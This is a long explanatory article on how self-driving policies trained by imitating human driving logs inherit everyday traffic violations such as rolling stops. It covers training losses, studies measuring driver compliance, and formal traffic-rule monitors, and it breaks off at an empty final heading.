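# How agents trained by imitation inherit everyday rule-breaking from human demonstrations

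## Learning to act from recorded human behavior

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy the recorded behavior of someone who already knows how. It is the dominant way to train self-driving cars, according to the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, and the recordings mostly show people driving on ordinary roads. People break traffic rules, some of them routinely, so a system that learns to copy human driving can also learn to break those rules.

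Suppose a car trained this way approaches a stop sign at a junction with no other cars or pedestrians in sight. It slows well before the line, drops to about walking pace, and continues through without stopping. The car detects the sign and slows for it, but doesn't stop because it learned to drive from people who rolled through a great many empty junctions in the same way.

### From a driving log to a policy

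Developers train driving agents on driving logs, which are recordings of sensor data and vehicle motion from real drives. They cut the logs into demonstrations, stretches of human behavior that each serve as a training example. A learning algorithm uses these demonstrations to fit a policy, a function that maps what the car observes to what it should do. The controlled car is called the "ego vehicle" to distinguish it from the cars around it. The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which treats driving as a supervised learning problem, like labeling photographs. The correct label for each recorded situation is whatever the demonstrator did.

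Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective in one line:

minimize over θ:  (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

Here oᵢ is the i-th recorded observation and yᵢ is what the human did next, either a pedal and steering command or the path driven over the following seconds. The policy's output is π_θ(oᵢ), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between that output and yᵢ. Training adjusts θ to make the average penalty over all N examples as small as possible. In the experiment in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), which uses the widely used CARLA driving simulator, L adds up the errors in throttle, brake and steering twenty times per second of driving. Models built on top of language models usually turn the human's path into a string of tokens, and L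 is larger when the model gives those tokens a lower probability.

That line does not include the traffic code. If the recorded driver crossed the stop line at 2 meters per second, training penalizes a prediction of 0, a full stop, but not a prediction of 2.

An end-to-end driving model applies this to the whole task by training one network to map sensor input to a planned path, with few or no hand-written driving rules. The older, modular design passes information through separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, and the planner is an obvious place for an engineer to add a rule that the car must stop at stop signs. An early end-to-end system, ALVINN, steered from camera images with a small neural network in the late 1980s, and Nvidia's DAVE-2 did so with a much larger one in the 2010s. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues,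 2026) describes a later move to networks that keep perception and planning as trainable internal stages, and then to generative models that borrow from image and language generation. The architectures differ a good deal, but Yang and colleagues find that they still largely rely on imitation to get started.

Cloning is now often the first of two stages. The second, post-training, refines the cloned policy and may use rewards, preferences or a stronger teacher. Xu and colleagues call imitation a "policy bootstrapper", meaning that it supplies a strong prior over normal driving but can't enforce safety by itself. Any habit copied in the first stage is part of that prior and must be found and undone in the second.

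### Why developers train on human driving

Human driving data is plentiful and needs no annotation, because the driver's own steering serves as the correct answer. *ChauffeurNet*, a 2018 Waymo project by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, had 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The public datasets listed by Xu and colleagues include a 2025 release with 310,895 clips recorded around the world.

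A car trained by imitation also drives in a way passengers like. For *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) asked a driver to take an instrumented Toyota Prius along 29 kilometers of highway-like road and drive naturally. They wanted a driving function that people would accept and trust, and good human drivers are comfortable to ride with.

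The strongest reason to learn from demonstrations is that much of driving is hard to write down as rules, such as how far to creep forward at a blind corner or when it is fine to squeeze past a parked van. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) describes hand-engineered planners as brittle. They need extensive manual tuning, and a change to one part can degrade the whole system. The survey also notes that a driver may sometimes have to break a rule to protect human life, so a planner that encoded the entire traffic code would still be incomplete. Demonstrations show what to do in all these cases without anyone having to state the underlying principle.

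The trouble is that the useful unwritten knowledge and the bad habits arrive in the same recordings. Xu and colleagues value real-world data partly for its region-specific driving habits, and later warn that demonstrations may contain suboptimal behavior. A local custom of rolling through stop signs fits both descriptions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) likewise lists, among the weaknesses of imitation, that inaccuracies in the expert's demonstrations pass on to the learner. ("Expert" is the standard word in this literature for whoever produced the demonstrations. In a driving log the expert may be nothing more than a person with a license.)

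### What the law asks: California

Whether a recorded drive contains a violation depends on where it took place. Take California. Section 22450 of the state's Vehicle Code, as Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) prints it, requires a driver who comes to a stop sign at an intersection to stop at the limit line. Where there is no line, the driver must stop before the near crosswalk, and where there is no crosswalk either, at the entrance to the other road. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* spells the duty out as a "full stop", which means reaching zero speed. A rolling stop, where the car slows and continues without reaching zero, doesn't satisfy it, and an empty junction is no excuse: Shouse Law Group, a law firm, gives the example of a driver who rolls through at 3 mph with no traffic around and has still violated the section. (Researchers who count full stops in sensor data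 have to treat some small speed as zero, and they don't all choose the same one.)

A driver facing a steady red light must stop and stay stopped. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21453* allows a right turn on red where no sign forbids it, but the driver must stop first and yield to pedestrians in the crosswalk and to vehicles close enough to be a hazard. Rolling through the turn at 5 mph is therefore a violation even where a right turn on red is legal.

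Section 21950 in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) also requires drivers to yield to pedestrians crossing in a marked crosswalk or in an unmarked one at an intersection. Unmarked crosswalks are difficult for a machine to detect because there may be no paint on the road for a camera to pick up.

California drivers must obey two separate speed rules. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22349* sets a general maximum of 65 mph, and 55 mph on two-lane undivided highways unless a sign allows more. The Basic Speed Law, quoted on Los Angeles County Public Works' *Speed Limits* page, also forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road surface. A program can easily check whether a driver exceeded the maximum, but it has difficulty judging whether a speed was prudent. A driver who keeps pace with traffic at 72 mph on a 65 mph highway breaks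 the numerical limit, even if that speed feels prudent.

### Three causes of a violation

A learned policy can fail to stop at a stop sign for quite different reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The policy may have copied a habit from the demonstrators. In that case, it classified the scene correctly and did what they commonly did in similar situations in the logs. This is an inherited violation, like the one at the empty junction above.

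The network may instead have misread the scene, either because a tree hid the sign or because it never learned to connect the sign with stopping. The second is more likely than it sounds, because a demonstration contains the slowing but not the reason for it. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) starts from the observation that copying a path does not explicitly identify which traffic light or stop line made that path correct. Examples of braking are also scarce. In Kieto's training set, which a simulator's autopilot generated, about 89% of the short windows showed straight driving and only 2% had any braking, so an average over all of them gives braking very little weight. *RedLight-VLA* requires the network to also output the state of the light and the stop line. This should help a network that doesn't recognize that it is at a stop line, but there is little reason to expect it to fix one that recognizes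 the line and rolls through anyway.

Or the car may have drifted into states that the logs don't contain. During training the policy sees only positions that the human driver reached. Once it drives by itself, a slight steering error puts it somewhere a little unfamiliar, its next prediction is a little worse, and the errors compound. Kieto gives the classic bound, which Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010:

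J(π_θ) ≤ J(π*) + O(T²ε)

J is the expected total cost of a drive, π* is the demonstrator, T is the number of decisions in the drive, and ε is the policy's error rate per decision in the situations the demonstrator visited. The T² appears because an error can happen at any of T steps and can spoil as many as T steps after it. At twenty decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 1,200, so T² is 1.44 million.

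That is an upper limit, and how badly errors compound in practice varies a lot. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even for systems that damp out disturbances on their own, if both the demonstrator and the imitator are smooth and deterministic. They also found ways around the result, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. The behavioral clone that Acerbo and colleagues trained as a baseline left its lane within a few seconds. Bansal and colleagues found that, even with 30 million examples, pure imitation could get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. By contrast, Kieto's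 small policy learned from 3.3 hours of demonstrations and then drove for hours in the simulator without a collision, though with no other traffic on the road.

The bound also shows why inherited violations are a separate problem from compounding errors. Let the cost J count traffic violations. Research on compounding errors addresses the second term, T²ε. More logs and better sensors also reduce that term, to the extent that they make the policy's predictions more accurate. The first term, J(π*), is the number of violations the demonstrator commits. A policy that copied its demonstrator perfectly would have ε = 0 and would still break the rules as often as the demonstrator did.

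From the curb, the causes can be hard to tell apart. Bansal and colleagues describe a network that receives its own recent motion as one of its inputs. In the logs, a car that has begun to brake near a stop sign nearly always goes on to stop, so the network can learn to stop only when it has already begun to slow down. Put in charge of the car, it never begins, and it never stops. A bystander would see a car running a stop sign and might well blame human bad habits, when the humans in those logs had stopped. (The repair was to hide the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to look for other cues.)

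A policy can also break rules in ways that look human without learning from human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a policy that had learned by driving in simulation among copies of itself, with no reward for how it treated pedestrians. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross in only 39% of cases. Many human drivers would do no better, but the policy didn't learn the behavior from them. Resemblance to human behavior is therefore weak evidence that a policy inherited a violation from demonstrations. A convincing case would show that people in the logs did the same thing in similar situations, that the policy responded to the sign or the pedestrian in some way, and that it breaks the rule even when it starts from a position taken from a log.

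### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

That last check is an open-loop test. The tester feeds the policy a recorded situation and compares its predicted path with the recording. The prediction never moves the car. The usual score is displacement error, the average distance between the predicted path and the path the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car in a simulator or on a road, so each action changes what it observes next.

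Open-loop tests are easy to run but can mislead badly. Yang and colleagues note that two paths may be equally far from the human's even though one is smooth and the other is full of needless hard braking. These tests also can't reveal drift, because the car is returned to the human's recorded position before every prediction. Kieto's policy had an average steering error of about 0.013 on held-out data, on a scale from −1 to 1, but Kieto cautions that this figure alone does not show the policy can drive. Partly for these reasons, Xu and colleagues see evaluation moving toward closed-loop benchmarks such as CARLA and nuPlan.

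Unlike drift, an inherited rolling stop can appear in either kind of test, but detecting it requires comparing the path with the traffic rule. Displacement error compares the path only with the recorded drive. CARLA's own benchmarks count infractions, including a rolling stop if it is on their list.

According to NVIDIA, the newer driving models that reason in language are still trained mostly open-loop. The standard remedy for drift is closed-loop training, which exposes the policy to the consequences of its own actions. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), one of the best-known methods, the policy drives, an expert labels each state it reaches with the action to take, and the policy is retrained on those labels. This fills in states missing from the logs, but if the expert rolls through stop signs, the new labels will include rolling stops too.

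## How often people break traffic rules, on the road and in driving datasets

A cloned policy can inherit only the violations that its demonstrators commit, so it matters how often they commit them. Some researchers count violations at a junction, in person or through a camera. Others use a program to check every car in the kind of recordings that developers use for training against a traffic rule. Stop signs are the best-studied case, and most drivers don't stop at them when the junction is empty.

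### Stop signs

In *Compliance with legal regulations*, Feest observed whether California drivers in the 1960s obeyed stop signs under section 22450, which still applies there. He chose stop signs because the rule is plain and an observer can easily see whether a driver obeys it. Among drivers who met no cross-traffic, about 15% complied, 58% rolled through at 2 to 10 mph, and 22% went through at 10 to 20 mph, according to azbikelaw's *Stop Sign Compliance*, an annotated list of such studies.

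Several people have since made similar observations at stop signs. McKelvie observed drivers in Quebec between 1979 and 1985. *Behavior at stop sign intersections* covers 2,390 vehicles at eight junctions in two towns in the northeastern United States in spring 1998. In New Zealand, Andrew Gilbey and Kawtar Tani filmed more than 2,000 approaches to one junction (*Stop sign behaviour causes concern*, Massey University, 2018). Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions, and one that drove straight through appeared to be a state police car.

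The largest recent count is the *Driver Behavior Study*, which the cycling group Bicycle Colorado ran in summer 2025 with Obvio, a company that sells traffic cameras. They filmed 196 locations, including 37 stop signs, for 30 minutes each and used software to classify what drivers did. According to Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* (2026), 44.5% of vehicles at stop signs did not properly stop.

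Share of drivers who came to a full stop:

| Study | No cross-traffic | With cross-traffic | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feest, California (from azbikelaw) | about 15% | – | – |
| McKelvie, Quebec | 12.1–33.3% | 59.4–77.7% | – |
| *Behavior at stop sign intersections*, northeastern US | – | – | about 15% |
| Massey University, New Zealand | 17% | 68% | – |
| NBC Connecticut | – | – | about 24% |
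| Bicycle Colorado | – | – | 55.5% |

Cross-traffic makes the biggest difference to whether drivers stop. In both Quebec and New Zealand, drivers were several times as likely to stop when another car was coming. Those drivers would presumably have stopped at a yield sign too, to avoid pulling out in front of someone. The stopping rates without cross-traffic are therefore a better measure of the stop sign's own effect, and they range from about one driver in eight to one in three.

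This also means that a single percentage for "all drivers" depends heavily on how busy the junction was. If the two New Zealand rates stayed fixed, the overall rate of full stops at a quiet junction, where one driver in ten meets a conflicting car, would be 0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 22%. At a busy junction, where seven in ten do, it would be 0.7 × 68% + 0.3 × 17%, or about 53%. This difference, which comes from traffic alone, covers nearly the whole gap between the Connecticut and Colorado figures.

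I would not put all of the gap down to traffic, though.

The studies also differ in what they count as a stop. Feest's slowest rolling band begins at 2 mph, so a car that crossed the line at 1 mph presumably counted as stopping. Observers at the curb must judge by eye whether the wheels stopped turning. Bicycle Colorado gives no speed for its "proper" stop, and a lenient setting in the software would raise its figure.

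Recordings from inside cars also show that drivers are more likely to slow or stop at a stop sign when other vehicles are present. InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022) uses data from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, which fitted recording equipment to the cars of about 3,100 ordinary drivers in six US states between 2011 and 2014. The study sorted approaches to rural stop signs into full stops, rolling stops and no stop. At T-junctions, a full or rolling stop was "55.53x more likely" when there was a vehicle on the main road. This must be an odds ratio, because 55 times even a 2% probability would exceed 100%. It would raise an even chance of at least slowing to about 98%. At all-way stops the ratio was 7.6. Drivers who had been speeding on the way to the junction had roughly twice the odds of not stopping. Because the analysis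 counts full and rolling stops together, these ratios don't show what made drivers more or less likely to make the full stop that the law requires.

Gilbey also found that drivers imitate each other at stop signs. When the car in front rolled through, 11% of the drivers behind it stopped, compared with 17% of those with no car in front. When the car in front stopped, the driver behind was no more likely to stop. Gilbey expects compliance to fall over time as bad examples spread. The other counts are hard to use to check this because they come from different junctions in different countries.

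### Pedestrians, red lights and speed

Drivers do little better at yielding to pedestrians. Robert Schneider's team at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee watched 20 intersections without traffic lights or stop signs on weekdays between 5 and 7 p.m. Of the 364 drivers who had the chance to yield to someone crossing, 16% did so, according to Streetsblog's *Most Milwaukee drivers don't yield to pedestrians at crosswalks* (2018). In St. Paul, Minnesota, Nichole Morris and her colleagues measured a yield rate of 32% before they began a campaign to improve it, according to Streetsblog's *Want drivers to yield to pedestrians?* (2018). Both rates are lower than that of the self-play policy, which stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians in simulation.

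Morris's team then more than doubled the St. Paul rate with methods from psychology, so the habit can change. The Milwaukee researchers found that speed limits and street design also affect yielding, and CTS's *Lowering speeds, adding signs could encourage yielding for pedestrians* describes work in Minnesota with similar findings. A developer who collects logs on slow streets with good signs will record more yielding than one who collects them on fast roads nearby.

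The Colorado cameras recorded a violation rate of 1.7% at red lights, compared with 44.5% at stop signs in the same state and summer. This may be because drivers who run a red light risk meeting cross-traffic that has a green one, and can't as easily convince themselves that the junction is empty. The training data for a policy that imitates such drivers would contain many rolling stops and very few cars going through on red.

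Across all 196 Colorado locations, 7,867 of 49,242 vehicles (16%) had at least one violation. That total is a poor guide to what a driving policy might inherit, because it includes drivers who held a phone or wore no seatbelt, which can't be seen in the car's path. It also includes anyone driving even slightly above the posted speed limit.

How often people speed, like how often they yield, depends on circumstances. Bicycle Colorado reports that the number of people speeding on Highway 119 in Boulder fell by 80% after cameras went up there in July 2025. A policy trained on logs from that road would learn different speeds depending on whether the logs were recorded before or after the cameras went up.

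### Writing a traffic rule as a program

Nobody can count violations by eye in a dataset with millions of vehicle tracks. A rule monitor, a program that checks a recorded or planned path against a formally written traffic rule, can count them automatically. Someone has to write that formal rule first, and legal language contains many words a program can't evaluate.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked through German law for dual carriageways to see what this takes. They used linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logical statements. Every rule has the same form:

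always (premise ⇒ conclusion)

A rule's premise is the condition under which it applies, and its conclusion is what must then be true. In the rule for safe lane changes, the premise is that the car is crossing a lane boundary, and the conclusion is that it is a safe distance from the vehicle behind.

A rule's exceptions go into its premise. German drivers may not pass on the right, except in an acceleration lane, in a lane that splits off from the main carriageway, in dense traffic, or on a multi-lane road in a built-up area that isn't a motorway. "Dense" has to be given a number, and Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 meters. The law also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. They set this difference at 10 km/h, a figure from a court ruling about trucks, because they had no better source.

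A monitor of this kind answers yes or no. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, also measures by how much a driver met or broke the rule. Take the rule that speed v(t) must always stay at or below a limit. Its margin is

ρ = min over t of (limit − v(t))

so a driver who peaks at 72 mph on a 65 mph road scores −7. A stop sign needs "at some moment" in place of "always": at some point in the last stretch before the line, speed must fall to v₀ or less, where v₀ is the small speed that counts as zero. The minimum becomes a maximum:

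ρ = max over t of (v₀ − v(t)) = v₀ − (lowest speed reached)

When v₀ is 0.2 meters per second, a car that never goes below 2 meters per second scores −1.8, and one that slows to 0.3 meters per second scores −0.1. A yes-or-no monitor would record a violation for both, even though the second car nearly stopped.

### Following distance and speed in the Waymo Open Motion dataset

Earlier researchers had computed such margins from a simulation. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) set out to compute them from real traffic, using simpler formulas of their own. They used the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six US cities, and scored every vehicle from 0 to 1 once per second.

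For following distance, they imagined the stretch of road that a car would cover in three seconds at its current speed v. If another vehicle ahead occupied part of that stretch, at a distance c, the score was

RC_dist = c / 3v

and otherwise it was 1. Since c/v is the gap in seconds, the score is simply that gap divided by three. A driver two seconds behind the next car gets 0.67, and a driver one second behind gets 0.33.

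For speed, the score was

RC_speed = min(1, limit / v)

which gives 1 to anyone at or below the limit, and 0.90 to someone doing 72 mph on a 65 mph road. Bogdoll and colleagues averaged each score over the moments of a scenario, then over its vehicles, then over all scenarios. The results were 0.867 for following distance and 0.967 for speed.

The score of 0.867 is an average degree of conformity, not the share of drivers who comply. It could come from every driver following at 2.6 seconds, or from six in ten scoring a perfect 1 while the other four follow at two seconds. The actual distribution is closer to the second case. Somewhat over half of the drivers scored 1, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 2.25 seconds. Hardly any scored below 0.4, or 1.2 seconds.

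More than 60% of drivers kept strictly to the speed limit, and almost none scored below 0.75 for speed. Under the formula Bogdoll and colleagues use, a car scores 0.75 at 1.33 times the limit, so drivers rarely exceeded the limit by more than a third, rather than the 25% the paper reports. The typical speeder in these recordings goes a little over the limit, and extreme speeding is rare.

There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these numbers:

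- The three-second rule is recommended practice in the United States, not law. A score below 1 means that a driver ignored good advice. It may or may not mean that the driver broke a rule.
- A car with nobody in front of it scores 1 for following distance. Some of the "perfect" drivers had no one to follow.
- The speed analysis leaves out vehicles below 80% of the limit, to exclude parked cars and traffic jams. So the 60% describes drivers who were moving freely enough to speed, and the share among all vehicles would be higher.
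- Some detections are wrong. The lowest following scores come mostly from scenes where the dataset shows two vehicles overlapping, which would be a crash if it were real.
- Each car gets the speed limit of the nearest lane on the map, up to 10 meters away. That is wide enough to assign a car the limit of a neighboring road.

Most of these affect the exact percentages more than the overall pattern. People in the dataset often follow less than three seconds behind the car ahead and often drive slightly too fast, so a model trained on them would have many examples of both.

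### Merging traffic in Germany and China

Esterle and colleagues tried their monitor on recordings of two merges, one in Germany and one on a Chinese highway, from the public INTERACTION dataset. Drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time at the German merge and about 4% of the time at the Chinese one.

The German and Waymo monitors require different gaps, so the eight percent figure can't be compared directly with the Waymo analysis, where close to half the drivers fell short at some point. The German rule requires enough room to stop if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes, and Esterle and colleagues allowed one second for the driver to react. If both cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the required gap is the distance covered in that second. A driver two seconds behind would then satisfy the German monitor but score only 0.67 on the Waymo one. The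 reaction time alone makes a large difference, since an earlier study that left it out found far fewer violations.

The measured rate of unsafe lane changes depends heavily on the denominator. About one lane change in four came too close to the car behind, but these violations take up a tiny fraction of the total recording time because crossing a lane boundary counts as a single instant. For imitation, the one-in-four figure is the relevant one, since a policy about to change lanes will draw on what people did when they changed lanes.

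Esterle and colleagues found that about 1% of vehicles at the German merge, and more than 2% at the Chinese one, broke the rule that drivers from two lanes should take turns where one lane ends. The comparison between countries is weaker because they held Chinese drivers to German rules. They also note that a difference could come from the regulations, local custom or the traffic at the two sites.

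In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote a monitor for Chinese traffic law. They used metric temporal logic, which can require something to happen within a set time. Where the law gave no number, they based the threshold on what drivers in the dataset did. For example, the monitor lets a car straddle a lane line for up to six seconds while changing lanes, because 99.92% of the recorded lane changes took no longer.

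Basing the time limit for crossing a lane line on how long drivers in the dataset take is a sensible way to get a usable monitor, but it makes the monitor useless for measuring how often drivers cross too slowly. If the limit is set so that 99.92% of drivers meet it, the measured violation rate will be 0.08%. If every driver in the dataset crossed slowly, the monitor would treat slow crossing as legal.

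The highway results also depend on the traffic. In a 290-second recording, cars most often broke the speed and distance rules, and most of the speed violations were for driving below the minimum. The monitor flagged one car for doing 58 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 110, but congestion made it hard to drive faster. Another car seems more clearly at fault because it was following the next vehicle at 70 km/h with a gap of 8.12 meters, or about 0.4 seconds.

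At a junction, Yu and colleagues' monitor flagged many drivers for leaving their "virtual lane", the path they should follow across the open middle. They attribute this to having defined the lane as a perfect circular arc with no tolerance. They also state that all the traffic-light violations in their statistics involved a yellow light, but one of their illustrated examples, from the same recording, is a car they describe as crossing the line on red.

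### Red lights in SinD 2.0

*SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest violation rates for cars. Its dataset, filmed by drones at six signalized intersections in four Chinese cities, covers about 53,000 road users over 22.8 hours and includes maps and traffic-light states. A rule-based program found 19,550 violations by motor vehicles.

Red-light running rates were 18.06% and 14.04% at two intersections in Chongqing, and lower at the other four sites. At a third Chongqing site, drivers crossed solid lane lines shortly before the stop line at a rate of 52.86%. Cyclists and other non-motorized traffic in Tianjin ran red lights at a rate of 41.71%.

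An 18% rate of red-light running would be about ten times the Colorado figure, and it deserves some suspicion. Li and colleagues say they measured it at the stop line, but not whether they divided by every vehicle that crossed the line or only by those that arrived when the light was red. They also don't say whether they excluded right turns on red, which Chinese law generally permits at an ordinary round red light. Suppose 1,000 vehicles cross the line, 180 of them on red, and 130 of those 180 are making a lawful right turn. Counting the lawful turns as violations would give a rate of 18% instead of 5%.

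The site's layout may add to the problem. Li and colleagues describe the intersection with the 18% rate as compressed and roundabout-like, with most conflicts coming from weaving. The program has to match each car to a lane and each lane to a light, which is probably harder there than at a plain crossroads. The researchers acknowledge that the labels carry over any errors in the map, the matching and the vehicle tracks, and that they have yet to audit the labels by hand on a larger scale. Until someone does, the 18% is best treated as the share of cars worth checking.

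### Thresholds, sites and sensors

Sensor noise makes it particularly hard to count full stops in a dataset. If a tracker locates a car ten times a second with an error of 10 centimeters, a parked car that seems to jump 10 centimeters between two readings appears to be moving at 1 meter per second, or about 2 mph. A monitor that counted only speeds of exactly zero as stops would find none. Smoothing the track removes most of the jitter, but it can also erase a real stop that lasted only an instant. Sampling once per second, as Bogdoll and colleagues did, is fine for measuring following distance but could miss a brief stop.

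The speed below which a driver counts as stopped can change the result a lot, because so many drivers nearly stop. In Connecticut, about 71% of drivers rolled, and each small increase in the threshold would reclassify some of them as having stopped.

Researchers also rarely pick their sites at random. Bicycle Colorado chose places where residents had raised safety concerns, though it included quiet roads as well as busy ones. It and its partner, Obvio, both want more automated enforcement, and Obvio sells the equipment. These are reasons not to treat 44.5% as the rate for Colorado as a whole, though they don't make the count wrong. Violation rates varied widely between sites, with 4.2% of 493 vehicles committing a violation at one junction in Golden and 85% of 84 vehicles at one in Denver. The INTERACTION recordings that Esterle and colleagues used have a similar slant because they come from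 selected bottleneck periods, as Li and colleagues point out.

Penalties may explain some of the remaining differences. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that American drivers kept to speed limits better than expected because the fines are high. Yu and colleagues make the same argument about China, where drivers are punished severely for running red lights but not for running yellow ones.

### Whose driving a model copies

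An end-to-end driving model needs camera images, and only the recording car has them, so the model copies that car's driver and not the surrounding traffic. Even a perfect count of violations is therefore of limited use if it covers other drivers.

When a company records driving data with its own fleet, the driver is often a trained test driver. Test drivers know that their employer keeps the recording, so they probably stop more often than the public does, but none of the studies above counted them separately. Tesla collects driving data from its customers, who are much more like the drivers in the roadside counts. Acerbo and colleagues' policy could copy only one driver's habits, and Kieto's had no human habits to inherit because it learned from an autopilot.

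Models that predict or simulate traffic also learn from the cars around the recording car. According to Li and colleagues' figures, the Waymo Open Motion dataset has about 7.6 million tracks. Each of its 103,354 segments has one recording car, so recording cars account for roughly one track in 70. The averages of 0.867 and 0.967 therefore almost entirely reflect the behavior of other drivers. They are good evidence of what a prediction model trained on the dataset would learn, but weak evidence about an end-to-end model trained on the driving of Waymo's own cars.

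A controlled car can still inherit the habits of passing drivers. Bogdoll and colleagues mention that developers can apply a prediction model to the ego vehicle and use its output as a path to follow. The car then drives as the model predicts a typical driver would. Drone recordings such as SinD 2.0 have no ego vehicle, so every demonstration comes from a passing member of the public. Li and colleagues trained Diffuser, a path-generating model, on recordings of these drivers.

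## How cloning turns a common violation into a policy

If most demonstrators roll through empty junctions without stopping, a policy cloned from them may do so at the same rate, do so every time, or drive through at a speed that none of them used. Which it does depends on the loss that training minimizes, how the car turns the network's output into an action, and how much of the scene the car's sensors capture.

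### What each training loss converges to

Suppose the logs contain many approaches to empty junctions that the policy cannot distinguish. The driver stopped in 20% of them and rolled over the line at 5 mph in the rest. The 20% is close to what observers counted at empty junctions in Quebec and New Zealand. Suppose also that the data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible average penalty, so that any remaining violation is not a failure of training.

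Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the usual penalty for actions that form a fixed list, such as "stop" and "roll". It is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to whatever the human did. If the policy gives stopping a probability q, its average penalty is

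−0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q)

The derivative, −0.2/q + 0.8/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.2. The result is the same for longer lists. Let p(a) be the share of humans who took action a in this situation, and q(a) the policy's probability for it. Then

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) measures how varied the human behavior is and doesn't depend on the policy. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are identical. The best policy under this penalty therefore matches the human distribution, including its violations.

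If the car picks its action at random using the learned probabilities, it stops 20% of the time, as the humans did. If it always picks the most likely action, it never stops. Sampling at a reduced "temperature" τ gives a rate in between. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the chance of stopping is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%. A developer can therefore cut the rate of full stops by more than two-thirds by changing this one setting, without retraining the network.

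Always choosing the most likely action can also make a policy better than its demonstrators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that this amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. They trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at a level of about 1500. Weak chess players make different mistakes, so a majority vote usually filters out a given blunder. But most drivers make the mistake of rolling through an empty junction, so the policy copies it.

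The vote also removes rare violations. If 1.7% of drivers run a red light, as the Colorado cameras recorded, a policy that takes the most likely action should never run one, provided such drivers are a minority in every situation the policy can distinguish. A violation that is rare overall may be the norm in some situations, such as right turns on red late at night.

Other policies output a speed or a path directly, without probabilities, and train on squared error. If the policy crosses the line at speed v, its average penalty is

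0.2(0 − v)² + 0.8(5 − v)²

The derivative is 2v − 8, so the average penalty is lowest at v = 4. In general, minimizing squared error produces the average of what the humans did. The policy therefore rolls through at 4 mph every time, although nobody in the logs drove at that speed. Its average penalty is 4, whereas a policy that always stopped would have an average penalty of 20.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes absolute error (L1) as a common choice for driving policies. With 20% of demonstrations at 0 mph and 80% at 5 mph, the average penalty for a speed v between 0 and 5 mph is 0.2v + 0.8(5 − v) = 4 − 0.6v, which falls until v reaches 5. Minimizing absolute error gives the median human speed, so this policy always rolls at 5 mph.

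The table also shows what happens if the shares are reversed, so that 80% of drivers stop and 20% roll at 5 mph.

| Policy | 20% of drivers stop, 80% roll | 80% of drivers stop, 20% roll |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from learned probabilities | Stops 20% of the time | Stops 80% of the time |
| Takes the likeliest action | Never stops | Always stops |
| Trained on squared error | Always crosses at 4 mph | Always crosses at 1 mph |
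| Trained on absolute error | Always crosses at 5 mph | Always stops |

Cloning can make a violation universal if most demonstrators commit it, and can remove it if only a minority do. Even a policy that crosses the stop line at 1 mph would pass some tests, because some researchers count any speed below 0.5 meters per second as a stop, and 1 mph is about 0.45 meters per second.

Real policies are more complicated than this table. A car makes several decisions a second, and each one changes its speed at the next. The network's output may also be unable to represent the human distribution. For continuous actions, Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the log-likelihood of a Gaussian, or bell curve, as the typical penalty. A bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent one group that stops and another that rolls. The best fit to the 20/80 example has a mean of 4 mph and a standard deviation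 of 2 mph. A policy that samples from it picks a speed below 1 mph only about 7% of the time, and its most likely speed is again one that nobody drove.

Squared error doesn't always produce an average path, either. The planner in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step toward a drivable path. The network learns the direction of each step using squared error, and different starting noise leads to different paths. With ideal training on the 20/80 logs, about a fifth of the starting points would lead to a full stop and the rest to a roll.

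Their planner draws 16 paths and keeps the one that a separate scoring program ranks highest. If each path had a 20% chance of including a full stop, the chance that at least one of the 16 did would be 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. In nearly every case, then, the scoring program's ranking would determine whether the car stopped.

### Learning when people break the rule

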